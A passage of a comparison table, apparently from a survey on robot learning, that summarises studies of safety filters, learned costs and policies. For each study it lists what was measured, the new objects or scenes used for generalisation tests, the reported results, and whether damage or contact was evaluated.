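| Liu and Ding | Distance from an object to its goal | Instances and kinds, with new kitchens | Correlation of 0.697 to 0.843 on instances and 0.635 to 0.740 on kinds | No |
| *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* | A filter for avoiding named objects | Three objects, with instances and kinds combined | Collisions rose from 26% to 52% when grabbing and from 38% to 56% when wiping | Only contact |
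| Zhang and colleagues | A policy, from programmed costs | Homes, lighting, colours and textures, but no reported kind of object | Cost 83.58% below FLaRe's, with a moderate rise in navigation after visual changes | In part, through contact and disturbed objects |
| Ebert and colleagues | A classifier for relative positions | All objects, with five example images per task | More successes than with two other whole-image costs | No |
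| Yoon and colleagues | Policies from slots, regions or whole images | Colours and numbers of objects | Stable when only the objects to avoid had new colours, much worse when the agent had to compare new colours | No |
| Blüml and colleagues | Policies for Atari games | Visual details and rules of the games | Masks helped with visual changes but not reliably with new rules or a new river | No |
| Munzer and colleagues | A relational reward | Number of blocks | Almost no change when stacking, a clear drop when unstacking | No |
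| Nakamura and colleagues | A filter from whole-scene codes | Bags of sweets | Prevented spills from two new Skittles bags but not from two M&M's bags | Yes, spills |
| *OopsieVerse* | Policies, with a programmed damage penalty | No separate set of objects | Safe completion rose from 13% to 33% when shelving a box | Yes, simulated damage |
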